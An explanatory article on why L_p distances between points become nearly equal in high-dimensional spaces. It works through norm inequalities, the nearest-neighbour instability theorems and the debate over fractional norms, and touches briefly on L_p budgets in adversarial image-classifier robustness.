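# Why L_p norms become ineffective as distance measures in high-dimensional spaces

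## What is an L_p norm, and what is a distance used for?

An L_p norm measures the length of a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. Each value of p gives a different norm. Setting p = 2 gives ordinary straight-line length, and p = 1 gives the length of a walk along a street grid. The distance between two vectors is the length of their difference. Computer programs use these distances to compare photographs, DNA sequences and customer records, which can all be represented as lists of numbers. For many kinds of data, the distances between points become nearly equal as the number of coordinates rises, until the nearest point is hardly nearer than the farthest. Database researchers were writing about this effect by the late 1990s. Since then, researchers who study attacks on image classifiers have used the same norms to limit how much an attacker may change a picture.

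### The norms and their relatives

Take a vector x with coordinates x_1, …, x_d. The number of coordinates, d, is its dimension. For p of at least 1, the L_p norm is

‖x‖_p = (|x_1|^p + … + |x_d|^p)^(1/p).

When p = 1, the formula adds up the absolute values of the coordinates, which gives the Manhattan, or city-block, distance. When p = 2, it gives the ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows, the coordinate with the largest absolute value increasingly dominates the sum, and in the limit the norm, written L_∞, equals that value.

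A norm is a measure of a vector's length that has three properties. Only the zero vector has length zero. Multiplying a vector by a number multiplies its length by the absolute value of that number. The length of the sum of two vectors never exceeds the sum of their lengths. This last property is called the triangle inequality, and for distances it means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

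For p between 0 and 1, the formula still produces a number, but the triangle inequality fails. With p = 1/2, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have length 1, while their sum (1, 1) has length (1 + 1)² = 4. Going from the origin to (1, 1) through (1, 0) covers a distance of 2, while going straight there covers 4, so the straight line is no longer the shortest path, as François, Wertz and Verleysen (2007) point out in *The Concentration of Fractional Distances*. Such a length is called a quasinorm, though many papers write "fractional norm" or "prenorm". Some fast search methods depend on the triangle inequality, and Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban (2020) note in *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse of dimensionality* that those methods cannot work with a quasinorm.

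L_0 is the number of non-zero coordinates. It comes from dropping the outer root in the L_p formula and letting p shrink towards 0, because |x_j|^p then tends to 1 for every non-zero coordinate and stays at 0 for the rest. L_0 obeys the triangle inequality but lacks the scaling property (doubling a vector leaves the count unchanged), so it is not strictly a norm, although people often call it one.

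For the vector (3, −4, 0) the values are:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L_0 | two non-zero coordinates | 2 |
| L_1/2 | (√3 + √4)² | 13.9 |
| L_1 | 3 + 4 | 7 |
| L_2 | √(9 + 16) | 5 |
| L_∞ | the larger of 3 and 4 | 4 |

The values in the table decrease from the L_1/2 row down. For any vector, raising p never increases the length. L_0 is not part of this sequence because its definition has no outer root.

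The differences between L_p norms are easy to see by drawing their unit balls, the sets of all vectors with length at most 1. In the plane, the L_2 ball is a disc, the L_1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, and the L_∞ ball is a square with corners at (±1, ±1). The L_1/2 ball is a four-pointed star whose sides curve inwards. The boundaries of these shapes all meet the axes at the same four points, at distance 1 from the origin, and differ only in how far they reach between the axes. Along the diagonal, the star ends at (0.25, 0.25), the diamond at (0.5, 0.5), the disc at about (0.71, 0.71) and the square at (1, 1). The star gets thinner as p decreases. At p = 0.1, its boundary crosses the diagonal about 0.001 from each axis, and Mirkes and colleagues found that a plot of it looks just like a cross. The set of vectors with an L_0 count of at most 1 is an actual cross, made up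 of the two axes and infinite in extent.

### An image as a vector

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat a grey image of h by w pixels as a vector of hw numbers, each a brightness between 0 and 1. A colour image has red, green and blue values at every pixel, so it gives 3hw numbers. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is therefore a point in a space of 3 · 32 · 32 = 3,072 dimensions. An ordinary camera in 2007 took pictures of two to five million pixels.

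The L_0 distance between two images can count either the pixels that differ or the individual colour values that differ. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, and treat a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs. The maximum L_0 distance between two 32 by 32 images is therefore 1,024, rather than the 3,072 it would be if each colour value were counted.

The formula does not depend on where each coordinate is in the image. Shuffling the pixels of two images in the same way makes both look like noise but leaves every L_p distance between them unchanged.

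### How far two norms can disagree

In the table the L_1, L_2 and L_∞ lengths were 7, 5 and 4, which is not much of a disagreement. With 3,072 coordinates it can be enormous, and two inequalities fix its limits. The first holds for every p of at least 2:

‖x‖_2 ≤ d^(1/2 − 1/p) · ‖x‖_p.

The two sides are equal when all coordinates have the same size. If that size is c, the L_2 length is c · d^(1/2) and the L_p length is c · d^(1/p), so the ratio of the L_2 length to the L_p length is the factor d^(1/2 − 1/p). No other vector has a larger ratio, because the square root of the average squared coordinate never exceeds the p-th root of the average p-th power. For L_∞, 1/p is 0 and the factor is √d.

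The second inequality bounds the L_2 length from below:

‖x‖_∞ ≤ ‖x‖_2.

The inequality holds because the sum of squares includes the largest square. The two sides are equal for a vector with a single non-zero coordinate.

Similarly, the L_1 norm of a vector is at least as large as its L_2 norm and at most √d times as large. The two norms are equal when only one coordinate is non-zero, and L_1 is √d times L_2 when all coordinates have the same absolute value.

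Two vectors with 3,072 coordinates can have the same L_∞ length but very different L_1 and L_2 lengths. A vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere has length 1 in all three norms. A vector of all ones also has L_∞ length 1, but its L_2 length is about 55.4 and its L_1 length is 3,072. UT Austin's *Subsection 1.2.6 Equivalence of vector norms*, part of an online linear algebra course, proves the same bounds and concludes that a vector small in one norm is small in all the others, "modulo a constant factor". This is true for any fixed dimension d, but the constant is √d or d, depending on the norms. For a colour photograph of two million pixels, √d is about 2,450, so people using different norms may call very different changes "small".

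Geometrically, the first inequality measures how far the corners of an L_p ball stick out. The farthest point from the centre of an L_p ball of radius ε lies at L_2 distance ε · d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is the form used in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020). *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) applies the formula to 32 by 32 colour images. If every colour value moves by 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale, the change has an L_∞ length of 8/255, or about 0.03, and an L_2 length of 1.74.

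The gap between norms comes from measuring one vector in two ways, so it doesn't depend on chance or a collection of data. It differs from the near-equality of distances between many points, although both become more pronounced as d grows.

### Ranking points by closeness

The older use of a distance is to order data. *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1999) describes the basic task as finding the data point in a collection that is closest to a query point. The closest data point is the query's nearest neighbour. Image search works this way, with the user's picture as the query. A common classification method also uses nearest neighbours, giving a new item the most frequent label among them.

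The choice of norm can change which point is nearest to a query. For a query at the origin, the point (3, 3) is at L_1 distance 6 and the point (0, 5) is at L_1 distance 5, so (0, 5) is nearer. Their L_2 distances are about 4.2 and 5, so (3, 3) is nearer in L_2.

A nearest neighbour always exists, but it is not always worth finding. Beyer and colleagues give the example of a query close to the centre of a circle with all the data points on the rim. One of the points is the nearest, but only by a hair, and a small error in the recorded positions would hand the title to another. They call a query unstable, for a chosen small number ε, if most of the data points lie within (1 + ε) times the nearest distance. (This ε has nothing to do with the radius of a ball above.)

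Two numbers express how well the distances from a query stand apart. The relative contrast is

(D_max − D_min) / D_min,

where D_max is the distance from the query to the farthest data point and D_min the distance to the nearest. The relative spread is the standard deviation of the distances divided by their mean. If three shops lie 2, 4 and 6 km from home, the relative contrast is 2 and the relative spread about 0.41. If they lie 102, 104 and 106 km away, the differences in kilometres are the same, but the relative contrast has dropped to 0.04 and the relative spread to 0.016, and nobody would choose between the shops on distance. Distance concentration, the tendency of distances between independent points to become nearly equal relative to their size, means that both numbers fall towards zero as the dimension grows.

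Papers use different names for the relative spread. François and colleagues call it the "relative variance", although its numerator is a standard deviation. Biau and Mason (2013), in *High-Dimensional p-Norms*, call it the relative standard deviation, and Mirkes and colleagues call it the coefficient of variation.

Relative contrast depends on the number of points, because adding a point can raise the maximum distance or lower the minimum but can never bring the two closer together. If the data can take arbitrarily large values, the maximum distance can grow without limit as points are added, and François and colleagues doubt that relative contrast is still relevant in that case. Relative spread describes the whole distribution of distances, so it doesn't depend on just the nearest and farthest points.

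Neither number directly measures the quality of a ranking. Squaring all the distances in the second example roughly doubles the relative contrast, from 0.04 to 0.08, but leaves the order of the shops unchanged. Squaring also doubles the percentage error in each distance, so errors from a faulty odometer can distort the ranking as much as before.

### Limiting how far a point may move

The newer use of a distance is to limit how far someone may move a single point. Carlini and Wagner credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that a slight change to an image, often too faint for people to detect, can make a neural network misclassify it. An adversarial perturbation is a change chosen to make a model err without changing the correct answer.

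To test a model against such changes, a researcher must first choose a threat model, which states the changes an attacker may make to an input. It usually takes the form ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε, where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and ε is the budget, the largest size the perturbation may have in the chosen norm. An L_∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel, but each by at most ε. An L_0 budget limits how many pixels the attacker can alter, but not how much each one changes. An L_2 budget allows larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many.

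These are the usual choices, but there are others. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (2022) sets budgets in quasinorms, which come close to counting the coordinates that change. One of its results for 32 by 32 colour images uses an L_1/3 budget of 720. This lets an attacker change only eight colour values all the way from 0 to 1, because eight such changes have length 8³ = 512 and nine have length 729. Blum and colleagues also mention threat models that don't use an L_p norm, such as rotations of the image.

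Ranking compares many distances with one another, while limiting compares one length with a fixed number, so a limit still works when other distances are similar. Suppose a thousand photographs all lie between 18 and 19 units from a query in L_2. These distances rank the photographs poorly, but the ball of radius 1 around the query is still well defined and contains none of them. L_0, which counts the pixels that differ, is a more extreme case. Two unrelated photographs differ at almost every pixel, so almost every pair has nearly the same L_0 distance. This makes L_0 close to useless for search, but a limit of "at most ten pixels" is still clear.

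A norm can also work for ranking but fail as a limit. Suppose the same collection also includes a copy of the query with every colour value raised by 0.2. Its L_2 distance from the query is 11.1, well below 18, so a search finds it immediately. But if someone sets the budget at 11.1 to permit this harmless brightening, an attacker can turn forty black pixels white. On a 32 by 32 image of a handwritten digit, that can be enough to make a 1 into a 7.

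## Why do distances between random points become nearly equal as dimension grows?

An L_p distance adds up one contribution from every coordinate. When the coordinates vary independently, two points that are far apart in some of them are usually close in others, so the total is about the same for every pair. Similarly, a single die often lands far from its average of 3.5, but the total of 1,000 dice almost always falls within 5% of 3,500.

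### The sum inside a distance

Take two random points x and y, and write z_j = x_j − y_j for their difference in coordinate j. If D is their L_p distance, then

D^p = |z_1|^p + … + |z_d|^p.

Suppose that the differences z_1, …, z_d are independent and all follow the same distribution. Let μ be the mean of |z|^p and σ its standard deviation. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so D^p has mean dμ. The variances of independent terms also add up, so D^p has variance dσ² and standard deviation √d · σ. Going from 100 coordinates to 10,000 therefore multiplies the mean by 100 but the standard deviation only by 10. The relative spread of D^p is

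(√d · σ) / (dμ) = σ / (μ√d).

The distance itself is the p-th root of this sum, and taking a p-th root divides small percentage deviations by p. (The square root of 1.02 is about 1.01.) So for large d the relative spread of the distance is about

c_p / √d, with c_p = σ / (pμ) = sd(|z|^p) / (p · mean(|z|^p)).

François and colleagues derived this formula for every p above 0. Biau and Mason later proved it rigorously. Their proof requires the mean of |z|^m to be finite, where m is the larger of 4 and 3p, a condition that earlier work had left out. Bounded coordinates, such as pixel values, always satisfy it. The constant c_p depends on p and on the distribution of the differences, but the factor 1/√d is the same for every p, so quadrupling the number of coordinates halves the relative spread.

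The law of large numbers gives the same result, and François and colleagues use it in their proof. D^p/d is the average of d independent terms with the same distribution, so it converges to μ as d grows. Almost every pair of points then lies at a distance of about (dμ)^(1/p).

### Two random points in a cube

Let every coordinate of both points be uniform between 0 and 1, so that the points are images of pure noise. For this case He, Kumar and Chang (2012), in *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search*, give the mean of |z|^p as 2/(p+1) − 2/(p+2). With p = 2, μ is 2/3 − 2/4 = 1/6. The same formula with 4 in place of p gives the mean of z⁴, which is 2/5 − 2/6 = 1/15. The variance of z² is then 1/15 − (1/6)² = 7/180, so σ is 0.197 and

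c_2 = 0.197 / (2 · 1/6) = 0.59.

Dividing by √d gives the last column of this table.

| Dimension | Same size as | Typical L_2 distance | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | | 1.3 | 0.24 | 19% |
| 100 | | 4.1 | 0.24 | 5.9% |
| 3,072 | a 32 by 32 colour image | 22.6 | 0.24 | 1.1% |
| 150,528 | a 224 by 224 colour image | 158 | 0.24 | 0.15% |

The standard deviation is the same in every row. Demartines proved this for the L_2 length of any random vector with independent, identically distributed coordinates, in a theorem that François and colleagues restate. The mean length is √(ad − b) plus an error that shrinks as 1/d, and the variance is b plus an error that shrinks as 1/√d, where a and b depend on the distribution of the coordinates but not on d. For the difference between two points in the cube, a is 1/6 and b is 7/120. Both formulas contain b because the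 mean squared length, which is exactly ad, equals the square of the mean length plus the variance.

As d grows, the scatter of L_2 distances stays at about a quarter of a unit while the distances grow as √d. The distances therefore become nearly equal relative to their size, though not in absolute terms. Demartines concluded that random vectors of high dimension seem to lie on the surface of a sphere.

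The distances cluster around a value that depends on the query. Suppose the query is an all-black image, which is a corner of the cube, and the other points are images of random noise. Each colour value then contributes 1/3 to the mean squared distance, so the typical distance for a k by k colour image is √(3k²/3) = k. A black image of 32 by 32 pixels is about 32 units from nearly every noise image. For a mid-grey query, each colour value contributes 1/12, and the typical distance is only 16. The relative spread is about 0.8% for both queries, a little less than the 1.1% for two noise images. Moving the query from the corner to the centre of the cube halves the typical distance but leaves the relative spread the same, so the nearest point stands out no more than before.

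### The theorem of Beyer and colleagues

The derivation so far assumed independent coordinates, which are rare in real data. Neighbouring pixels, for example, tend to have similar brightness. Beyer and colleagues proved that distances become nearly equal under a much weaker assumption.

Their setting is as follows. For each dimension d, draw n data points independently from one distribution, and draw a query independently of them. The number n stays fixed. The distribution may change with d in any way, and the coordinates of a point may depend on one another. Let D be the distance from the query to a data point, and write E for the mean. The theorem states that if, for some constant p above 0,

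Var( D^p / E[D^p] ) → 0 as d → ∞,

then for every ε above 0 the probability that D_max ≤ (1 + ε) · D_min tends to 1. Put differently, the relative contrast falls below any positive number you care to name.

The proof is short:

1. Divide D^p by its mean and call the result V. Then V has mean 1, and the condition of the theorem makes its variance shrink to 0. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance that V differs from 1 by more than δ: it is at most Var(V)/δ². For any fixed δ, this chance shrinks to 0.
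2. Each of the n data points has its own V. The chance that at least one of them strays from 1 by more than δ is at most n times the chance for a single point. Since n is fixed, this also shrinks to 0.
3. With a probability that tends to 1, then, all n values lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. The largest divided by the smallest is at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ), which is as close to 1 as we like if δ is small enough.
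4. All the distances had the same divisor, so this ratio equals (D_max/D_min)^p. Its p-th root is D_max/D_min, which must also be close to 1.

Beyer and colleagues justify steps 2 and 3 with Slutsky's theorem, a general result on limits. Their printed proof omits the power p, but taking the root in step 4 corrects this.

The proof does not use coordinates, so D can be any non-negative measure of distance and d can be any index that goes to infinity. The proof relies only on the variance of the scaled distances going to zero. For p = 1, that variance is the square of the relative spread, so the theorem shows that when the relative spread of typical distances vanishes, the nearest and farthest points become equally far. Independent coordinates are one way to meet this condition, but there are many others.

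The condition is also close to the weakest possible. Durrant and Kabán proved a converse in 2009. As stated by Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025) in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, the converse is that if the relative variance (the square of the relative spread) does not tend to 0 and the dataset is large enough, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest does not converge to 1. This is why distances do not become nearly equal when the data are confined to a line or a plane.

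### Correlated coordinates that still satisfy the condition

Three examples from Beyer and colleagues show how far the theorem reaches beyond independent, identical coordinates.

In one of them, every coordinate correlates with every other, and each new coordinate varies more than the last. The example uses independent variables U_1, U_2, …, where U_i is uniform between 0 and √i. The first coordinate is U_1, and each later coordinate is U_i plus half of the coordinate before it. The condition still holds because the correlation between two coordinates roughly halves with each extra place between them. It is about 1/2 for neighbouring coordinates but about 1/1,000 for coordinates ten places apart. A long vector therefore contains many stretches that are almost independent, and their contributions offset each other much as those of independent coordinates would.

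In another example, the coordinates are independent and coordinate i follows a normal distribution with variance 1/i, so the later coordinates hardly vary. The theorem still applies, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit and the early terms eventually become a small part of it. But the sum grows only as the logarithm of d, so the distances become nearly equal very slowly. For L_2, the relative spread is about 11% for d = 3,072 and still 7% for d = 150,528. Reducing it to the 1.1% of the uniform cube would take more than 10^35 coordinates, far more than any real dataset has.

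The remaining example places the points uniformly on the surface of the unit cube. The coordinates are dependent, because if all but one of them lie strictly between 0 and 1, the last must be exactly 0 or 1. The usual law of large numbers does not apply, because it assumes that the distribution of the terms stays fixed as the sum grows, and here the distribution of every coordinate changes with d. The condition still holds, because a random point on the surface has one coordinate equal to 0 or 1 and d − 1 that are uniform, and in high dimension that one coordinate has almost no effect on the distance.

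### How soon the contrast disappears

The theorem describes a limit but gives no rate of convergence, so Beyer and colleagues also ran simulations. They generated a million data points and 1,000 queries, and averaged the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest. With independent uniform coordinates, this ratio was around ten million in one dimension. It had fallen by six orders of magnitude by ten dimensions, and by 20 dimensions the farthest point was only about four times as far away as the nearest. Data with correlated coordinates of growing variance gave almost the same results.

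From these results they concluded that nearest-neighbour search can become unstable with as few as 10 to 20 dimensions. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a ratio of four. A shop 2 km away is still a better choice than one 8 km away, and by their own definition the query is not unstable unless ε is large. The ratio does fall from ten million to four, but it then approaches 1 slowly. For a million uniform points in 3,072 dimensions, it is about 1.1 under the normal approximation.

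They also tested about 13,500 real images, each represented by a colour histogram, which records how much of each colour the image contains. They reduced each histogram from 256 numbers to 64 by principal components analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. For 15% of queries, at least half of the images lay within three times the distance to the nearest neighbour. When they used the distance to the tenth-nearest image instead, the figure rose to 50%.

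Beyer and colleagues say that the nearest neighbour was "perhaps" meaningful in this image collection, but point out that the contrast in distances is far lower than experience of two or three dimensions would suggest. The contrast is still higher than for random points. For 85% of the image queries, more than half of the collection was over three times as far away as the nearest image. For 13,500 points with 64 independent uniform coordinates, a formula from He and colleagues gives an average distance only about 1.5 times the nearest. The 64 numbers for each image evidently do not behave like independent ones.

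Low contrast also makes searches slow. Many search programs store the distance from each data point to a few reference points, or pivots, and use the triangle inequality to skip most of the collection. Suppose a program is looking for points within distance r of a query. If the query is 10 units from a pivot and a data point is 16 units from it, the two are at least 6 units apart, so the program can skip that point if r is below 6. Pestov (2010) explains in *Indexability, concentration, and VC theory* that this method fails when nearly all points are equally far from the pivot. The stored distances then hardly differ, and r has to be large because the nearest neighbour is almost as far away as an average point, so the program can rule out almost no points. In a simulation with 100,000 normally distributed points, the effect was already pronounced at 14 dimensions.

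Beyer and colleagues found signs of the same problem in other researchers' published tests. If reading the whole collection in order takes 15% as long as reading it in scattered pieces, as they assumed, then comparing the query with every point beat two well-known index structures, the SS tree and the R* tree, in every ten-dimensional case. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) also describes the loss of contrast as a key mechanism behind the decline of similarity search in high dimension.

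### What the number of points does

The theorem keeps n fixed, but distances would become nearly equal even with infinitely many points. François and colleagues addressed the objection that the effect only reflects a shortage of data, which arises because any practical number of points leaves a high-dimensional cube almost empty. They used the relative spread, which does not depend on n and falls as 1/√d. A larger dataset is more likely to contain a point close to the query, but the extra points only reach further into the tails of a distribution of distances that is already narrow.

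He and colleagues estimate how much closer the nearest neighbour is than the average point. For large d, the sum D^p is approximately normal. The expected number of data points below a given threshold is n times the probability of falling below it, and the nearest neighbour lies roughly where this number equals 1. For random points in 3,072 dimensions with p = 2, the nearest of a thousand points is about 3% closer than the average point, the nearest of a million about 5%, and the nearest of a billion about 7%. He and colleagues call the average distance divided by the nearest distance the "relative contrast". In principle it grows without limit as points are added to a space of fixed dimension, but they note that the growth is very slow in high dimension.

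Biau and Mason derived the limiting distribution of the gap between the farthest and nearest points as d grows with n fixed. For L_2, the gap approaches a constant times the range (largest minus smallest) of n draws from a standard normal distribution. In the earlier example of a black image and a million noise images, the constant is about 0.26 and the range averages 9.7, so the gap is about 2.5 units. The gap is this size both for 32 by 32 pixel images, where the distances are around 32, and for 224 by 224 pixel images, where they are around 224. A billion noise images would widen it only to about 3.1.

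In high dimensions, it can take an enormous number of points before one is likely to be much closer than the rest. Step 2 of the proof above multiplies the failure chance of one point by n, so the resulting bound is useful only if that chance is much smaller than 1/n. When the coordinates are independent, Chebyshev's inequality shows only that the chance shrinks as 1/d, so n has to grow more slowly than d. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much smaller bound for d independent terms that all lie between 0 and 1: the chance that their average falls at least t below its mean is at most exp(−2dt²). For example, suppose that we want a neighbour at half the typical distance in 3,072 dimensions. The average squared difference must then fall from 1/6 to 1/24, so t is 1/8, and the chance is at most exp(−96), or about 2 in 10^42. A collection would need more than 10^41 points before such a neighbour became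 likely.

Giannella (2009), in *New Instability Results for High Dimensional Nearest Neighbor Search*, turned this kind of bound into a general theorem. The theorem applies to data in the unit cube, even if their coordinates depend on one another. The number of points may grow with d, but more slowly than any exponential function. For example, it could be d^10 or 2^√d, which is about 5 · 10^16 for d = 3,072. Under these conditions, for every query in the cube and every ε above 0, the probability that all the distances from the query to the data points lie within a factor of 1 + ε of one another tends to 1 as d grows.

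The theorem also requires the peak of the data's probability density, β, to grow more slowly than exponentially, so that the points cannot crowd into too small a part of the cube. This condition makes it possible to handle dependent coordinates. The chance that a data point lands in any given region is at most β times the region's volume, and that volume is the chance that a point with independent uniform coordinates lands there. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the uniform point and makes its failure chance exponentially small. For dependent data, the failure chance is therefore at most β times an exponentially small number, and for the whole collection it is at most n times that. Neither β nor n grows fast enough to offset the exponential decrease.

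Pestov proves a similar result for the distances among the data points themselves, under assumptions that draw on the concentration of measure. If the distances are scaled to have mean 1 and the number of points grows more slowly than exponentially, the probability that all pairwise distances lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε tends to 1.

Giannella shows that with more than [4(1 + ε)]^d points and p of at least 1, near-equality is no longer certain in the limit, at least for a set of queries whose share of the cube does not shrink exponentially. The proof only shows that the limiting probability of near-equality is below a number slightly above 99%. For d = 3,072, the threshold number of points has at least 1,850 digits.

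An example from Beyer and colleagues shows why the number of points must grow exponentially with dimension for the nearest point to stay much closer than the farthest. Let all data points and queries be random corners of the unit cube. A d-dimensional cube has 2^d corners, so a collection of about that many points has a good chance of containing the query itself, at distance 0. In 20 dimensions the cube has 1,048,576 corners, about as many as there were points in the simulations. This helps to explain why the farthest point in the 20-dimensional simulation was still four times as far away as the nearest. In 3,072 dimensions, a million points would cover only a tiny fraction of the corners.

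## Does a smaller p keep distances apart?

When coordinates are independent and identically distributed, the relative spread of L_p distances is about c_p/√d, so changing p can help only by increasing the constant c_p. Around 2000, a group of database researchers argued that the choice of p matters a lot, and that high-dimensional searches should use L_1 or even a p below 1. Their advice became popular, and researchers were still debating it in 2025.

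### The gap between the farthest and the nearest point

Beyer and colleagues had proved that the gap between the farthest and the nearest point, D_max − D_min, becomes small compared with D_min. This leaves open what happens to the gap itself. Hinneburg, Aggarwal and Keim (2000), in *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?*, answered that question for independent coordinates between 0 and 1 and a query at the origin. The average gap scales as

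d^(1/p − 1/2).

It therefore grows as √d for L_1, stays about constant for L_2, and shrinks to zero for L_3 and every higher norm.

This law follows from two results of the previous section. The typical distance is (dμ)^(1/p), where μ is the mean of |z|^p, and the relative spread is c_p/√d. Multiplying the two gives the standard deviation of the distances, c_p · μ^(1/p) · d^(1/p − 1/2). For a fixed number of points, the gap is proportional to this standard deviation.

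Hinneburg and colleagues showed only that the average gap for n points is between 1 and n − 1 times the gap for two points. For a million points, their upper bound is a factor of nearly a million, while the limit law of Biau and Mason gives a factor of about 8.6 for every p.

Hinneburg and colleagues concluded from the scaling law that nearest-neighbour search in high dimension is meaningless for L_3 and above, but that L_1 and L_2 distances "may reveal important properties of the data". The following table tests this for distances between two random points in the unit cube.

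| Norm | Standard deviation, d = 100 | Standard deviation, d = 10,000 | Relative spread, d = 100 | Relative spread, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_1 | 2.4 | 23.6 | 7.1% | 0.71% |
| L_2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 5.9% | 0.59% |
| L_3 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 5.3% | 0.53% |

The standard deviations behave very differently, as the law predicts, but the relative spreads all fall by a factor of ten, and L_3 is only slightly worse than L_2. If L_3 distances are meaningless in 10,000 dimensions, L_1 distances are probably not much better.

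The absolute gap is a poor guide because it depends on the units. Dividing every L_1 distance by d gives the average difference per coordinate and preserves the ranking of the points, but the gap then shrinks as 1/√d. Cubing every L_3 distance also preserves the ranking, but makes the gap grow as √d. The shrinking gap between the original L_3 distances also doesn't make their ranking more sensitive to measurement errors. If every coordinate has a small independent error, the random error in an L_3 distance shrinks with dimension at the same rate as the gap.

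Hinneburg and colleagues noted that the relative contrast also vanishes for L_1 and L_2, because the nearest distance grows as d for L_1 and as √d for L_2. For L_3, the nearest distance grows as d^(1/3) while the gap shrinks as d^(−1/6), so the ratio of the gap to the nearest distance again falls as 1/√d. They suggested a practical approach that did not depend on the choice of norm, which was to find, for each query, the coordinates in which the data cluster around it and measure distance only in those.

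### The proposal to use p below 1

A year later, the same three researchers turned from the absolute gap to the relative contrast. Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, considered two random points in the unit cube, again with the query at the origin. They proved that the average relative contrast, multiplied by √d, tends to

C · √(1/(2p + 1)),

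where C does not depend on p. The factor comes from the moments of a uniform coordinate u. The mean of u^p is 1/(p + 1), and its standard deviation is p/(p + 1) times √(1/(2p + 1)). Dividing the standard deviation by p times the mean leaves only the square root.

The factor is 0.45 for L_2, 0.58 for L_1 and 0.71 for L_1/2, so a smaller p gives more contrast. Their proof covers p = 1, 2, 3, ... and p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., and they relied on simulations for the values in between. They recommended L_1 over L_2, and "fractional" distances, with p below 1, over both.

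Aggarwal and colleagues tested how often L_1 gives a higher relative contrast than L_2 on a single dataset. They drew 10 uniformly distributed points, computed the contrast in both norms, and repeated this 1,000 times for each dimension. L_1 had the higher contrast in 85.0% of trials in two dimensions, 95.6% in ten, 97.1% in 20 and 98.2% in 100. Mirkes and colleagues later ran similar trials, but used each point in turn as the query and averaged the contrasts. With 10 points, L_1 had the higher average in 99.9% of trials in 20 dimensions. With 100 points, it did so in almost every trial from two dimensions upwards, and they attributed the earlier exceptions to the small samples.

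These percentages show how often L_1 has higher contrast than L_2, not how much higher it is. Aggarwal and colleagues described the contrast of L_1 as "significantly higher" from 20 dimensions on, but by their own formula its advantage over L_2 is about 29% in every high dimension.

They also tested whether small values of p help in practice. In one experiment, they ran k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and then moves the centres to fit their assigned points, on six well-separated clusters of 10,000 points each in 20 dimensions. With p = 0.3, k-means put about 99% of the points in the right cluster, compared with 89% for the Euclidean distance.

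The Euclidean errors don't seem to come from low contrast, however. In the run whose counts Aggarwal and colleagues printed, one centre held 8,750 points from one cluster and 9,954 from another, while two centres shared nearly all the points of a third cluster. K-means often gets stuck in such an arrangement when its starting centres are badly placed, whatever distance it uses. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that p = 0.3 separates clusters better.

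Their other experiment used labelled data from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets for testing learning algorithms. They removed the labels, found each query's nearest neighbours, and counted how many shared the query's label. More matches suggest a more meaningful distance. The last column gives the count for records picked at random.

| Dataset | L_0.1 | L_1/2 | L_1 | L_2 | L_10 | L_∞ | Random |
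|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 522 | 474 | 449 | 402 | 353 | 341 | 153 |
| Musk | 998 | 893 | 683 | 405 | 272 | 163 | 140 |
| Breast cancer | 5,299 | 5,268 | 5,196 | 5,052 | 4,172 | 4,032 | 3,021 |
| Segmentation | 1,423 | 1,471 | 1,377 | 1,210 | 1,031 | 300 | 323 |
| Ionosphere | 2,954 | 3,002 | 2,839 | 2,430 | 1,836 | 1,769 | 1,884 |

The trend is clear, especially in the musk data. L_∞ did worse than random choice on two of the five datasets. Aggarwal and colleagues explained that L_∞ depends only on the coordinate in which two points differ most, which poorly summarizes hundreds of coordinates, and that other high norms give too much weight to a few noisy coordinates.

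A test with added noise supports this explanation. As random values replaced more of the entries in the machine data, the number of matches declined. With L_10, matches fell to the level of chance once 40% of the entries were random. With L_1, this happened at 60%. The decline was slowest with L_0.1.

### How much a smaller p gains

Aggarwal and colleagues placed the query at the origin, a corner of the cube, and said that this costs no generality. The 1/√d rate is indeed the same for other queries, but the constant is not. For two random points, the relevant quantity is the difference z between two independent uniform coordinates. With the moments of z from the previous section, the formula for c_p simplifies to

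c_p = ½ · √((p + 5)/(2p + 1)).

This constant is 0.50 at p = 4, 0.59 at p = 2, 0.71 at p = 1 and 0.83 at p = 1/2. It keeps rising as p falls but stays below √5/2 (about 1.12). For noise images of 32 by 32 pixels, the relative spread is 1.1% in L_2, 1.3% in L_1, 1.5% in L_1/2 and still only about 2% when p is close to 0.

Switching from L_2 to L_1 raises the relative spread of distances as much as deleting 30% of the coordinates would, and switching to L_1/2 raises it as much as deleting about half. In the limit of small p, distances in 3,072 dimensions have the same relative spread as L_2 distances in 860. Since 860 dimensions are still far too many for random points to have a clear nearest neighbour, a smaller p hardly solves the problem. It multiplies the relative spread by a constant, but the spread still shrinks as 1/√d.

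Mirkes and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with 10,000 uniform points in up to 200 dimensions. They tried eight values of p from 0.01 to infinity. A smaller p always gave a higher relative contrast and relative spread, but all the curves had the same shape, and the differences shrank as the dimension rose.

### When a larger p gives more spread

The ordering, with small p at the top, depends on the coordinates being uniformly distributed. François and colleagues complained that people had used the result of Aggarwal and colleagues to justify fractional distances "in all sorts of situations" without checking whether it applied. François and colleagues used their formula for c_p, which holds for any distribution of the coordinates, to construct a counterexample.

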